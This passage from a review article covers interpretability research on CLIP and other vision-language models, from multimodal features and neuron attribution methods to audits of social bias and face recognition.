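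*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports features that respond to both text and images. Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to photographs of the bridge. The autoencoder had never received activations from images, so its training could not have created the link between the text and the photographs. Another feature, for backdoors in code, also responded to pictures of devices with concealed cameras. These examples show that the model has shared features, but not how common they are.

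Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tested whether individual features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, respond to the same concept in pictures and words. They collected the image patches and words that most activated each feature. AI models then summarised the patches and the words separately and judged whether the two summaries agreed. At layer 5, 77% of the features with a clear subject had a summary for both pictures and text, but the two summaries agreed for only 29% of those.

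A feature can respond to both pictures and words even when the two have different subjects. One feature responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". Another responded to pictures of city skylines and to text about Pomeranian dogs. In other features the pictures and words did match, such as one for dogs with their tongues out.

Liao and colleagues added two penalties to the autoencoder's training to get cleaner features. They first divided each image into regions, using the patches' positions and the model's attention between them. One penalty encourages each feature to stay within one region, and the other encourages the patches of a region to share a few features. Neither acts on text directly, but the picture and text summaries agreed more often with the penalties added.

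The gain looks different when measured as a share of all features with a clear subject. Each cell in this table gives the result for the standard autoencoder, then the structured one. The last column is the product of the other two percentages.

| Layer | Summaries for both pictures and text | Of these, summaries that agree | Both present and in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
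| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

At three of the four layers, structured training produced a smaller share of features that responded to the same subject in pictures and words. The features that still responded to both were more consistent, but many others now responded only to pictures. This is useful for someone who wants clean labels, but it isn't evidence that structured training corrects the split between pictures and words.

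*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) reports a much smaller share in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. The researchers examined the first 5,000 features of a dictionary with about 131,000. For each feature, a larger model proposed one description of the pictures that activated it and another of the text that activated it. The researchers counted a feature as multimodal if its two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. They classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, so fewer than 5% of the features with a description were multimodal.

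The number of multimodal features depends on the threshold, falling from 223 at 0.7 to only 23 at 0.9. The method may also make the descriptions too similar, because the larger model received the accompanying text when it described pictures and the accompanying images when it described text. A fairer test would have the larger model describe each set without access to the other.

The shares of roughly 20–25% in Qwen and 5% in LLaVA-NeXT are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, layers and standards for agreement. AI models also made most of the judgments. The studies support the claim that language models contain features that respond to the same subject in pictures and words, but suggest that such features are a minority.

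Lanza and colleagues also forced individual features to be active. They asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person while setting one feature to about 20 times the average activation. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story more than the visual or textual one did. They tested only one feature of each kind, so the difference could easily be due to which features they chose.

### How closely these units resemble human concept cells

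A neuron in CLIP's image encoder that responds to both photographs and rendered text is reasonably comparable to the Halle Berry cell, since the patient saw both the photographs and the written name. The comparison is weaker for the Oprah Winfrey cell, which also fired for her spoken name, because CLIP's image encoder receives only images.

The later work on learned features also weakens Goh and colleagues' suggestion that the agreement between CLIP's two encoders resembles a human cell's response to a spoken name. A single human cell responded to both the picture and the spoken name, but the agreement in CLIP comes mostly from pairs of features that point in overlapping directions.

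Features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are a closer match, since they respond to pictures and text in the same layer. But they are spread over many neurons, while some of the human recordings came from single cells. Only about 6% of the responsive human units in the 2005 study and 5% of the features with a description in LLaVA-NeXT responded to both forms. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the two studies selected their units differently.

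The neurons in GPT-J are single units, and the evidence about their effects is stronger than the evidence from the human recordings. Schwettmann and colleagues could remove neurons and compare the captions before and after. Quian Quiroga's team recorded when a patient's cell fired, but did not switch the cell off to see whether the patient still recognised the person.

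## Tracing what a neuron does to the model's answer

A neuron can respond to a subject without affecting the model's answer. Later layers may give its activation almost no weight, or other neurons may supply the same information. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 for spiders, and a later unit adds their activations but caps its output at 1. Removing either one alone would leave that output at 1, even though "spider" is a good label for both neurons.

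*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that only an intervention can settle whether a language model uses a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) adds that a feature that stands out more in the activations does not necessarily have a larger effect when changed. For CLIP, researchers have used methods ranging from reading weights to intervening on activations.

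### Three neurons per class

Goh and colleagues started with a linear probe for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The probe gives each class c the score

score(c) = b_c + Σₙ w_cn xₙ

where xₙ is the activation of neuron n, w_cn is a learned weight and b_c is a constant. The probe was sparse, meaning that most of its weights were zero. Each class used only three neurons on average, out of about 2,560 in a layer the size of RN50-x4's.

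For 56.4% of the images, the correct class was among the five with the highest scores. Five random guesses would include the correct class 0.5% of the time. Goh and colleagues consider their result poor by modern standards, but they were surprised to reach it with so few neurons.

The weights are easy to interpret. Bird neurons count as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and string-instrument neurons for violins and banjos. These groupings roughly match WordNet, the database that supplies ImageNet's classes and sorts nouns into nested categories, such as dogs within mammals. Other neurons cut across those categories, such as one that supports many classes related to water. Neurons this broad can still improve top-five accuracy, because a bird neuron can help put several birds among the model's five guesses without distinguishing a magpie from a jay.

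Goh and colleagues suggest that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems, because CLIP did not train on ImageNet. But captions often contain words like "dog" and "bird", so CLIP's training data included much of the same hierarchy.

Like any probe, this one shows that the information is present, but not that CLIP uses it. Its weights are learned from ImageNet's labels, whereas CLIP's zero-shot answers depend on the text encoder and can draw on every neuron. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe may also give weight to only one, even if CLIP relies on both.

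### Weights from the caption

To find the weights that CLIP itself uses, Goh and colleagues approximated its score for an image and a caption as

score = x_imgᵀ W x_text / ( |x_img| |x_text| )

Here x_img is the list of activations in the penultimate layer, x_text is the caption's vector, and W is a fixed matrix that connects them. The numerator is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x_img for a fixed caption and linear in x_text for a fixed image. For any caption, W x_text gives the same neuron weights as in the search for a matching caption. These weights play the same role as the probe's, but they come from CLIP and require no labelled images.

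The formula uses one activation per neuron, which assumes that the neuron's activation is the same at every image position. In real photographs, activations vary by position, and CLIP combines the positions in an attention layer whose weights depend on the image. Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme". They also focus on the numerator, although changing a neuron's activation changes the length of x_img in the denominator.

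The researchers used this method to study how CLIP represents emotions, since English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. For each word on a list from a psychological "feeling wheel", they wrote three captions, such as "i am feeling bored", and calculated the neuron weights for each caption. A sparse classifier then picked out the neurons whose weights best distinguished each emotion from the others. The researchers removed some neurons by hand because they responded to bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent letters or words.

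| Emotion | Combination of neurons |
|---|---|
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

The combination of neurons for a word can also include neurons for objects and time periods. "Powerful" includes a lightning neuron, "creative" a painting neuron, and "embarrassed" the neuron for the years 2000–2012. The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and some other combinations include neurons for sensitive attributes of people.

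These combinations are incomplete. The classifier relies on differences between emotions, so it would leave out a neuron that adds equally to the score for every emotion word, such as one for faces, even if it adds a lot.

To check the approximation, Goh and colleagues ran CLIP on a blank image and raised the activation of the top neuron in each combination. The score for the matching emotion word went up. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than the weights alone. However, they tested only one neuron from each combination, and a blank image is very different from a photograph of a bored person. Even if the score for "bored" goes up, CLIP may choose "angry" if the grumpy neuron raises the score for that word more.

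Goh and colleagues also summarized the weights across the whole list of emotion words with a small number of factors. When they used two, the factors roughly matched two axes common in psychology, one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from calm to excited. When they used seven, the factors nearly matched a standard list of basic feelings, except that affection replaced disgust. These matches are weaker evidence about the image encoder than they may seem, because the calculation starts from the text encoder's vectors, which are already similar for words with similar meanings.

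### From a neuron through the attention heads

In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so the class token's final state is the sum of its starting value and the contributions of all the layers (*From Weights to Concepts*, 2026). *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) uses this sum to trace single neurons through the 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32.

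A neuron with activation pᵢ at position i adds pᵢw to the vector there, where w is a fixed list of output weights. Its influence on the image's final vector can be measured in different ways:

- **Direct effect:** what the neuron adds at the class token, carried straight to the output. This is P p₀ w, where p₀ is its activation at the class token and the matrix P turns the class token's final state into the image's vector.
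- **Indirect effect:** the total change in the output when a researcher replaces the neuron's activations with their averages and lets the later layers run as usual.
- **Second-order effect:** what later attention heads collect from the neuron at all positions, bring to the class token and pass straight to the output.

The direct effects of CLIP's neurons are almost the same for every image. Adding the same vector to every image cannot help CLIP distinguish a dog from a ship, so these effects explain little about its answers.

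The indirect effect covers every path, but other components can hide what the neuron does. Many neurons carry the same information, and later layers may also make up for a missing component. McGrath and colleagues described this self-repair in language models in 2023.

The second-order effect of a neuron on image I, leaving out normalization steps, is

φ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢʰ (P Vʰ w)

The sums run over all heads h in later layers and all positions i. aᵢʰ is the weight head h gives position i when it updates the class token, and Vʰ is the matrix the head applies to the vectors it moves. Only pᵢ and aᵢʰ depend on the image. Suppose a neuron's activations at three positions are 2, 1 and 0, and a head gives those positions weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The head then contributes (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.3) = 1.2 times the fixed vector in brackets. The neuron's second-order effect would be zero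 if no later head gave any weight to the positions where the neuron is active.

The formula leaves out the neuron's influence on later neurons and on attention weights. A neuron that acts mainly by changing the attention weights of later heads could strongly affect the model's answer and still have a small second-order effect.

To measure how much these effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over about 5,000 images, for all the neurons in a layer at once. They then measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The largest drops came from layers 8 to 10. In layer 9, they compared this with averaging the neurons' indirect effects:

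| Effect replaced by its average | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing only the neurons' second-order effects does more damage than removing their whole effect, a difference Gandelsman and colleagues attribute to self-repair. When the researchers replace the neurons' activations, later layers receive the altered values and can compensate. When they remove the second-order effects, they subtract them from the output after the later layers have run normally.

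Ordinary cancellation could explain part of it too. Suppose a layer's neurons add 5 to a score through the attention heads and subtract 3 through later neurons. Removing the first path lowers the score by 5, but removing the neurons lowers it by only 2, even without self-repair. The indirect effect is therefore the right measure for finding out what CLIP would do without a neuron, while the second-order effect is more useful for finding out what the neuron contributes.

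The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in a neuron's effect lies along a single direction. For second-order effects, this was about half. Yet when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect with a multiple of one direction, plus an average, the model lost almost no accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs. The other half of the variation therefore mattered little for that task.

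Each neuron's effect was also significant for fewer than 2% of the images. Averaging the effects on all the other images hardly changed the accuracy, but averaging them on just the 100 images where each neuron had its largest effect lowered it considerably. The pattern was similar in the larger ViT-L/14, although the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

### Describing the effect in words

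A neuron's direction lies in the same space as the caption vectors, so it can be described with text. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction r as

r ≈ Σⱼ γⱼ tⱼ

where the tⱼ are the vectors of a few words or phrases and the γⱼ are positive or negative weights. A program repeatedly picks the text that best fits the part of r not yet explained and recalculates the weights. It chose from up to 30,000 common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written for ImageNet classes.

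With 128 texts per neuron, CLIP's accuracy came close to the original. This is weak evidence that every text is meaningful, because 128 vectors chosen from 30,000 can fit many directions in a space of several hundred dimensions. One neuron's list began sensibly with "snowy" and "frost" but continued with "closings" and "advent". The images on which the neurons had the largest effects are a better check, and they generally matched the leading texts.

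The descriptions and images also suggested that the neurons were polysemantic. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the leading words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the top images showed both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues tested such overlaps by using the descriptions to make images that mislead CLIP.

### Why the neurons of 2021 looked cleaner

Goh and colleagues had judged 76% of the neurons in their sample to be interpretable and only 18% to be polysemantic. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect this result:

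| | Goh and colleagues | Gandelsman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
| Layer | Last convolutional layer | Mainly layers 8–10 of 12 |
| Criterion | Inputs that activate the neuron share a subject | Texts and images that match the neuron's effect on the output |
| Judge | The researchers, for 50 neurons | A program, plus examples that the researchers inspected |

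The criterion alone could account for much of the difference. A list of 128 texts makes almost any neuron seem to have several subjects. Even the Spider-Man neuron might get separate entries for spiders, masks and comic books. Neuron 2914 may be less mixed than its cars and boats suggest, because its image descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. Goh and colleagues might have labelled it "luxury", but that wouldn't explain another of its top descriptions, about the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

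Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, removed two of these differences by studying the last convolutional layer of RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50-x4. Only the final attention layer, which has 48 heads, separates these neurons from the output. Bu and Gandelsman used each image's actual attention weights, so they did not need the 2021 assumption that every position holds the same values.

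Reducing each neuron's effect to a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, so one direction did not fully capture these neurons' effects. Accuracy was 69.0% with two directions and 70.0% with four. A neuron's several directions can still correspond to related subjects. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its contribution through one particular head was strongest for clothing with butterflies on it.

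Bu and Gandelsman therefore propose pairs of one neuron and one head as a finer unit. Reducing each pair to a single direction did not lower accuracy, which follows from the formula, since a pair's contribution is always a multiple of that pair's fixed vector. A more informative result is that keeping the most important 20% of pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

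Many of these pairs were still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman found similar-looking top images for far more pairs than neurons, but there are 48 times as many pairs. Some descriptions also fitted badly. The leading words for one neuron were "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated", while its top images showed people. Neither this study nor the one on transformers reports a share of polysemantic neurons to compare with the 18% from 2021, so it remains unclear whether the architecture makes a difference.

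### Estimating the effect of every feature

Replacing an activation and running the model again is known as activation patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate that uses the gradient to cover all components at once. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, adapted it to learned features in CLIP. For a feature with activation a, the estimated effect on the image–text score y is

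R = y − y(a = 0) ≈ a · ∂y/∂a

In CLIP's last layer, this is approximately proportional to

a · [ cos(v, t) − y · cos(v, x) ]

where v is the feature's direction in the output space, t is the caption's vector and x is the image's vector. A simpler method, the logit lens, uses only cos(v, t), the similarity between the feature and the caption. The second term is there because CLIP's score depends on the direction of the image's vector and not on its length. Suppose y is 0.3 and a feature's similarity to the caption is 0.25. If its similarity to the image's vector is 0.5, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, so the feature raises the score. If that similarity is 0.9, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02, and the feature slightly lowers the score despite matching the caption. The same problem affects the 2021 combinations, because Goh and colleagues focused on the numerator.

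Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimates on 5,000 ImageNet images by setting features to zero in order of estimated effect. In a second test, they started with all features at zero and restored them in that order. They report that the score fell faster in the first test and recovered faster in the second when they ordered features by their estimates than when they used the logit lens. They then used the method to look for features that contributed unusually strongly to a wrong class, and found more than 220 failures. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

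Their most thorough check was on a medical version of CLIP. They trained a linear classifier on its image vectors to recognise melanoma, and found that a feature for a red background strongly influenced the "not melanoma" answer. When they added red to the photographs, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This confirms that the classifier relied on redness, although it doesn't prove that the information passed through that one feature. After they retrained the classifier with random changes along the feature's direction, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by only about 5 points.

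Changing the image can also correct mistakes about what activates a feature. Attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this in CLIP ViT-L/14 by adding patches one by one to a blank image. Patches chosen for their estimated influence restored a feature's activation much better than the patches where the feature had been most active.

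### Removing heads and connections

Attention heads are larger than neurons and easier to remove one at a time. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 attention heads in a ViT-B version of CLIP in turn and measured how well the model retrieved matching images and texts. Removing a single head improved average recall by up to 1.2%, so a component can make the model's answer worse. The largest of 144 results will partly reflect luck, but removing all the apparently harmful heads together helped on several test sets.

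In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) instead removed connections between components in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open reproduction of CLIP. They compared each photograph with a copy in which software had replaced the main object with plausible background. They dropped a connection from the circuit if having it carry the altered copy's activations had little effect on the score for the correct class. They considered a circuit faithful if the model kept nearly all its accuracy when only the remaining connections carried the original activations.

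This tests the role of the object more precisely than averaging does, because the altered copy keeps the background. However, a faithful circuit shows only that its connections are enough for the task, and other sets might be too. The method also treats all the neurons in a layer as one component, so it can't show which neurons matter.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed smaller units through several layers to learn how CLIP gets from a picture of something concrete, such as fire, to an abstract word, such as "angry". They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a neuron layer's output from its input. They estimated how much one feature contributes to a later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later feature's activation.

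Ding and colleagues tested CLIP with simple icons for 1,355 abstract concepts. Features for colours and shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before those for the abstract concept. CLIP processed images with rendered text by a different route. Intervening on the object features showed that they helped CLIP recognise the abstract concept. This goes further than the 2021 analysis of emotion combinations, which described only the last layer.

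The names of the steps are less certain than their effects. Ding and colleagues named each feature after concepts that another AI model had marked in the icons, and for each icon they allowed only concepts present in it. A feature that responds to both red things and circles would get the label "red" in an icon without a circle. This makes the chain easier to read, but it can hide that a step is polysemantic.

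## Checking for identities and sensitive associations

Some of the neurons that raise CLIP's scores for emotion words respond to groups of people. Goh and colleagues found that the combination of neurons for "accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, the combination for "confident" includes a neuron for being overweight, and the combination for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture. To look for such links, an auditor can list the neurons related to people and protected groups, find out what else activates them, measure the association in the whole vector, and then test the finished system.

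### Listing the units

An auditor can reasonably start with the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and search for each one using photographs, symbols and rendered words. Goh and colleagues found neurons closely related to age, gender, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parenthood. The LGBT neuron responds to rainbow flags and to the written word "LGBT". The researchers saw no evidence that CLIP can infer a person's sexual orientation from their face.

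CLIP represents ethnicity mostly through its region neurons, many of which respond to the faces most common in an area. An estimated 4% of neurons are regional (roughly 100 in RN50-x4). Only about 4% of these regional neurons cover Africa, which has around 15% of the world's population. An auditor who searched only for the names of ethnic groups could miss region neurons, because these may respond most strongly to flags and country names.

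The list should also include neurons for named people. If there is no neuron for a person or group, the auditor should still try a linear probe or learned features.

### Finding what else activates them

OpenAI's announcement of the 2021 findings named three neurons with harmful associations:

| Neuron | Responds to | Also responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | The Middle East | Terrorism |
| 395 | Immigration | Latin America |
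| 1257 | Dark-skinned people | Gorillas |

Goh and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Afraid", and to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". These are examples, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

Neuron 1257 might reflect racist captions, or it might partly respond to dark colours. To find out, an auditor could compare its responses to gorillas, black bears and dark-furred dogs, and to people of different skin tones in similar photographs. Even if the neuron does respond to darkness, a system that relied on it could still repeat earlier incidents with photo-tagging software.

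CLIP's parenthood neuron responds to children, toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom". Goh and colleagues point out that CLIP could therefore treat parents differently when a child's drawing is visible behind them. Few auditors would think to test for this without first looking at what activates the neuron.

### Measuring the association in the whole vector

One neuron may respond to two subjects while other neurons distinguish them, so the auditor also needs to compare whole vectors. Goh and colleagues compared vectors for images of words. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52, higher than "Terrorist" had with any other word that doesn't contain "terror". The two words are spelled differently, so the similarity probably comes from their meaning. The comparison used written words, so it doesn't measure how CLIP treats photographs of Muslims.

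*MultiModal Bias* (2023) found that CLIP's image vectors for pictures representing Islam overlapped with those for pictures representing Arab nationality. The two sets of pictures often show similar things, so overlap between groups is not always a sign of prejudice.

For photographs, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how strongly CLIP associates a word c with women or men:

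d(c) = [ mean cos(x, c) over women − mean cos(y, c) over men ] / s

Here x and y are image vectors, c is the word's vector from the text encoder, and s is the standard deviation of the similarities across all the images. If a word has an average similarity of 0.24 to photographs of women and 0.22 to photographs of men, and s is 0.02, then d is 1. A positive d means CLIP associates the word more with women.

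Girrbach and colleagues calculated this for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image–text pairs, and compared it with the training data. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the captions that contain the word and whose images show only women or only men, then calculated the share of those images that show women. In a linear regression, these shares explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, depending on which photographs they used to measure the associations. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not white.

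For the comparison, the researchers automatically labeled the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people. The race labels agreed with human judgments about as well as two people agreed with each other, with kappa values of 0.64 and 0.65. Neither value is high, so the racial breakdown is approximate.

The same labels show who appears alongside words related to crime. Relative to their share of the data, men appeared with 63 such words 57% more often than expected, and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often as expected. A caption with one of these words may describe a victim or a police officer, so these figures don't show how often captions call people criminals.

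An auditor can't repeat this analysis for OpenAI's own models, because their training data is not public. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, acknowledges that the models learned many social biases from unfiltered image–text pairs.

### Testing what the system does

In *Evaluating CLIP*, an OpenAI study, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP ViT-L/14 classify 10,000 face photographs from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance racial groups. The labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related terms ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human terms ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women, and a non-human label to 4.9% of all the images.

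The table compares these results with the LAION-400M data. The second column shows how much more or less often each group appeared with crime words than expected.

| Group | Appearance with crime words (Girrbach and colleagues) | Crime-related labels (Agarwal and colleagues) | Non-human labels (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +51% | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | −22% | 24.9% | 5.5% |
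| South Asian (Indian in FairFace) | +13% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | +19% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | −22% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The non-human labels fit the concern raised by neuron 1257, although they came from a different CLIP model. The crime-related labels are more surprising, because CLIP gave them most often to white people. OpenAI's training data may differ from LAION-400M, but the choice of labels could also contribute to this result. Captions rarely mention that someone is white, so a label such as "White man" may match photographs weakly, making CLIP more likely to choose "criminal".

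Agarwal and colleagues added one label, "child", without changing the model. The share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their fifties hardly changed (19.1% to 18.6%). Because the choice of labels can affect results this much, an audit should use the exact labels that the finished system will use.

The threshold for showing a label also affects which associations a test reveals. Agarwal and colleagues tested photographs of members of the US Congress with a list of occupations. At a 4% threshold, the most probable labels included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both men and women. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" appeared for men. A system that displays only the most probable label would hide these associations, but they could still affect search results.

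For search systems, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) retrieves the 100 FairFace images closest to each word in a list of sensitive terms. One way to score such results is MaxSkew:

MaxSkew = max over groups of ln( share of the results / share of the collection )

If women make up half of the collection and 75% of the results for a word, the score is ln(0.75/0.5), or about 0.41. A score of zero means every group appears in the results in proportion to its share of the collection.

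A single score for a model can be misleading. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured how unevenly 29 CLIP models retrieved the right captions for different groups of people, both across all the photographs and within subsets such as sports or guitars. For gender, the models' ranking on sports photographs was almost uncorrelated with their overall ranking (−0.01). The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on photographs with guitars. Some of these differences may be noise, since a subset could have as few as 100 images, but they are still a good reason to test with images like the ones the system will receive.

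Ramos and colleagues also used the CLIP models to build systems that caption images and answer questions about them. They tested 28 combinations of bias measure, task and personal characteristic, but found no consistent relationship between a CLIP model's bias and the bias of the finished system. They attribute this to training, which made the image representations of different CLIP models more alike as each adapted to a fixed language model. The finished systems could still be biased, but picking the CLIP model with the lowest bias score may not make them fairer.

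Choosing a larger model is no more reliable. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how well 194 models could tell whether people in celebrity photographs had blond hair. They scored each model by its accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour it handled worst, typically blond men. The larger model did worse in 16 of the 26 comparisons where only model size differed.

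Models trained on more data tended to do better in this test, with a correlation of 0.57. Sarridis and colleagues also report a 25-point advantage for carefully selected training data, but that figure comes from a test about cars and their backgrounds and compares averages from different sets of models.

More data may not reduce every kind of bias. A model can get better at recognising blond men and still become more likely to give people offensive labels. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) repeated OpenAI's face-labelling test on pairs of models with the same design, one trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the other on 2 billion. Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier audits in which the larger of these datasets led to more bias.

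### Recognising individual people

Zero-shot classification also works when the labels are people's names. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 8,000 celebrity photographs. CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. CLIP RN50-x4 scored 52.8%, 38.1% and 37.3%. Specialised systems did better, but CLIP was not trained to identify faces.

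Celebrities appear in many captioned photographs. To find out how few are enough, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, developed a test of whether a model's training data included a person's photographs with their name:

1. Collect up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes theirs.
2. Put each name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
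3. For each template, have CLIP choose a name for every photograph, and keep the name it chooses most often.
4. Conclude that the person was in the training data if the right name wins for at least one template.

On models trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, the test detected at least 69% of 144 people who each appeared fewer than 300 times in the data. On the largest model, it detected about 60% of those who appeared only 25 to 50 times.

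The test never wrongly identified someone as part of the LAION data, but the researchers could find only eight suitable people who were not in it, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0% to 37%. Their experiments on a smaller dataset of 2.8 million images are more convincing because the researchers controlled who was in it. They added 75 photographs of each of 100 people and left out another 100 people. The test detected over 95% of the first group and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the second. When they added only one photograph of each person, the test still detected about a quarter of them with one version of the model.

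CLIP's ability to associate names with faces makes it easier to build a surveillance tool. A user can search a photo collection for someone by typing their name, without collecting labelled photographs or training a classifier. The main limit is that the model must already associate that person's name with their face.

Newer methods can remove that limit. *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024) adds a face recognition network to CLIP and converts the network's output into a substitute for a word in the caption. A user can then search for the person in one photograph doing something described in text, even if CLIP has no association with their name. *DP^2-VL* (2026) examines the related risk that someone could train a model on private photographs until it can recall what each person is linked to. Its benchmark has about 25 images for each of 70 people in seven everyday settings.

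The same kind of test can also protect people. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that someone could use the test as evidence that a company trained a model on their photographs without permission, and ask the company to delete their data. A negative result would not prove that the photographs weren't used, because the test missed up to three in ten of the people in LAION-400M. The test also requires photographs of the person, whereas *NAMESAKES* (2026) needs none to test whether an image generator has learned someone's identity.

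### Whether a sensitive neuron is a sign of prejudice

Goh and colleagues caution that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. They suggest that one CLIP neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, could help the model match a hateful image with a caption that argues against it. A content filter also needs to recognise such material. *PrivLEX* (2026) uses CLIP to find personal information in images. CLIP was accurate for concrete subjects such as passports, signatures and physical disabilities, but less accurate for abstract ones such as place of birth. Tools that warn people before they share a photograph of their passport and tools that search for other people's passports both depend on this ability.

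The objection holds for neurons that respond to a single sensitive subject, but it is weaker for a neuron that links a group to something harmful, such as terrorism. Detecting hatred of Muslims might require one neuron for Islam and another for terrorism, but a single neuron that responds to both in the same way makes it harder to tell a mosque from an attack.

The neuron for Asian culture raises the score for "pressured", but that alone doesn't show that CLIP treats people unfairly, because CLIP may still rarely choose that word for photographs of Asian people. An auditor could measure how often CLIP chooses it for photographs of people from different groups with similar expressions and backgrounds.

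### Whether removing a unit removes the association

Setting a harmful neuron to zero may change little if other neurons carry the same association. Suppose the vectors for "Terrorist" and "Muslims" have a length of 1 and a similarity of 0.52, and one neuron has a value of 0.3 in both. Removing it leaves a similarity of

(0.52 − 0.3²) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.47

This would be an unusually important neuron in a layer of about 2,560, yet most of the association would remain.

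Learned features can combine evidence from many neurons, so removing a feature may have a larger effect than removing a single neuron. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) switched off the features that responded most to particular social attributes. This reduced bias more than switching off random features did, and it cut age bias by 17.4%. Switching off age features also lowered the gender bias score from 10.6 to 9.2. Most of the gender bias remained, but the drop shows that the age and gender features were not fully separate.

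The method of removal matters as well. Rebuilding the vector without a feature also loses whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead subtracts the unwanted direction from the original vector:

v′ = v − (v · e) e

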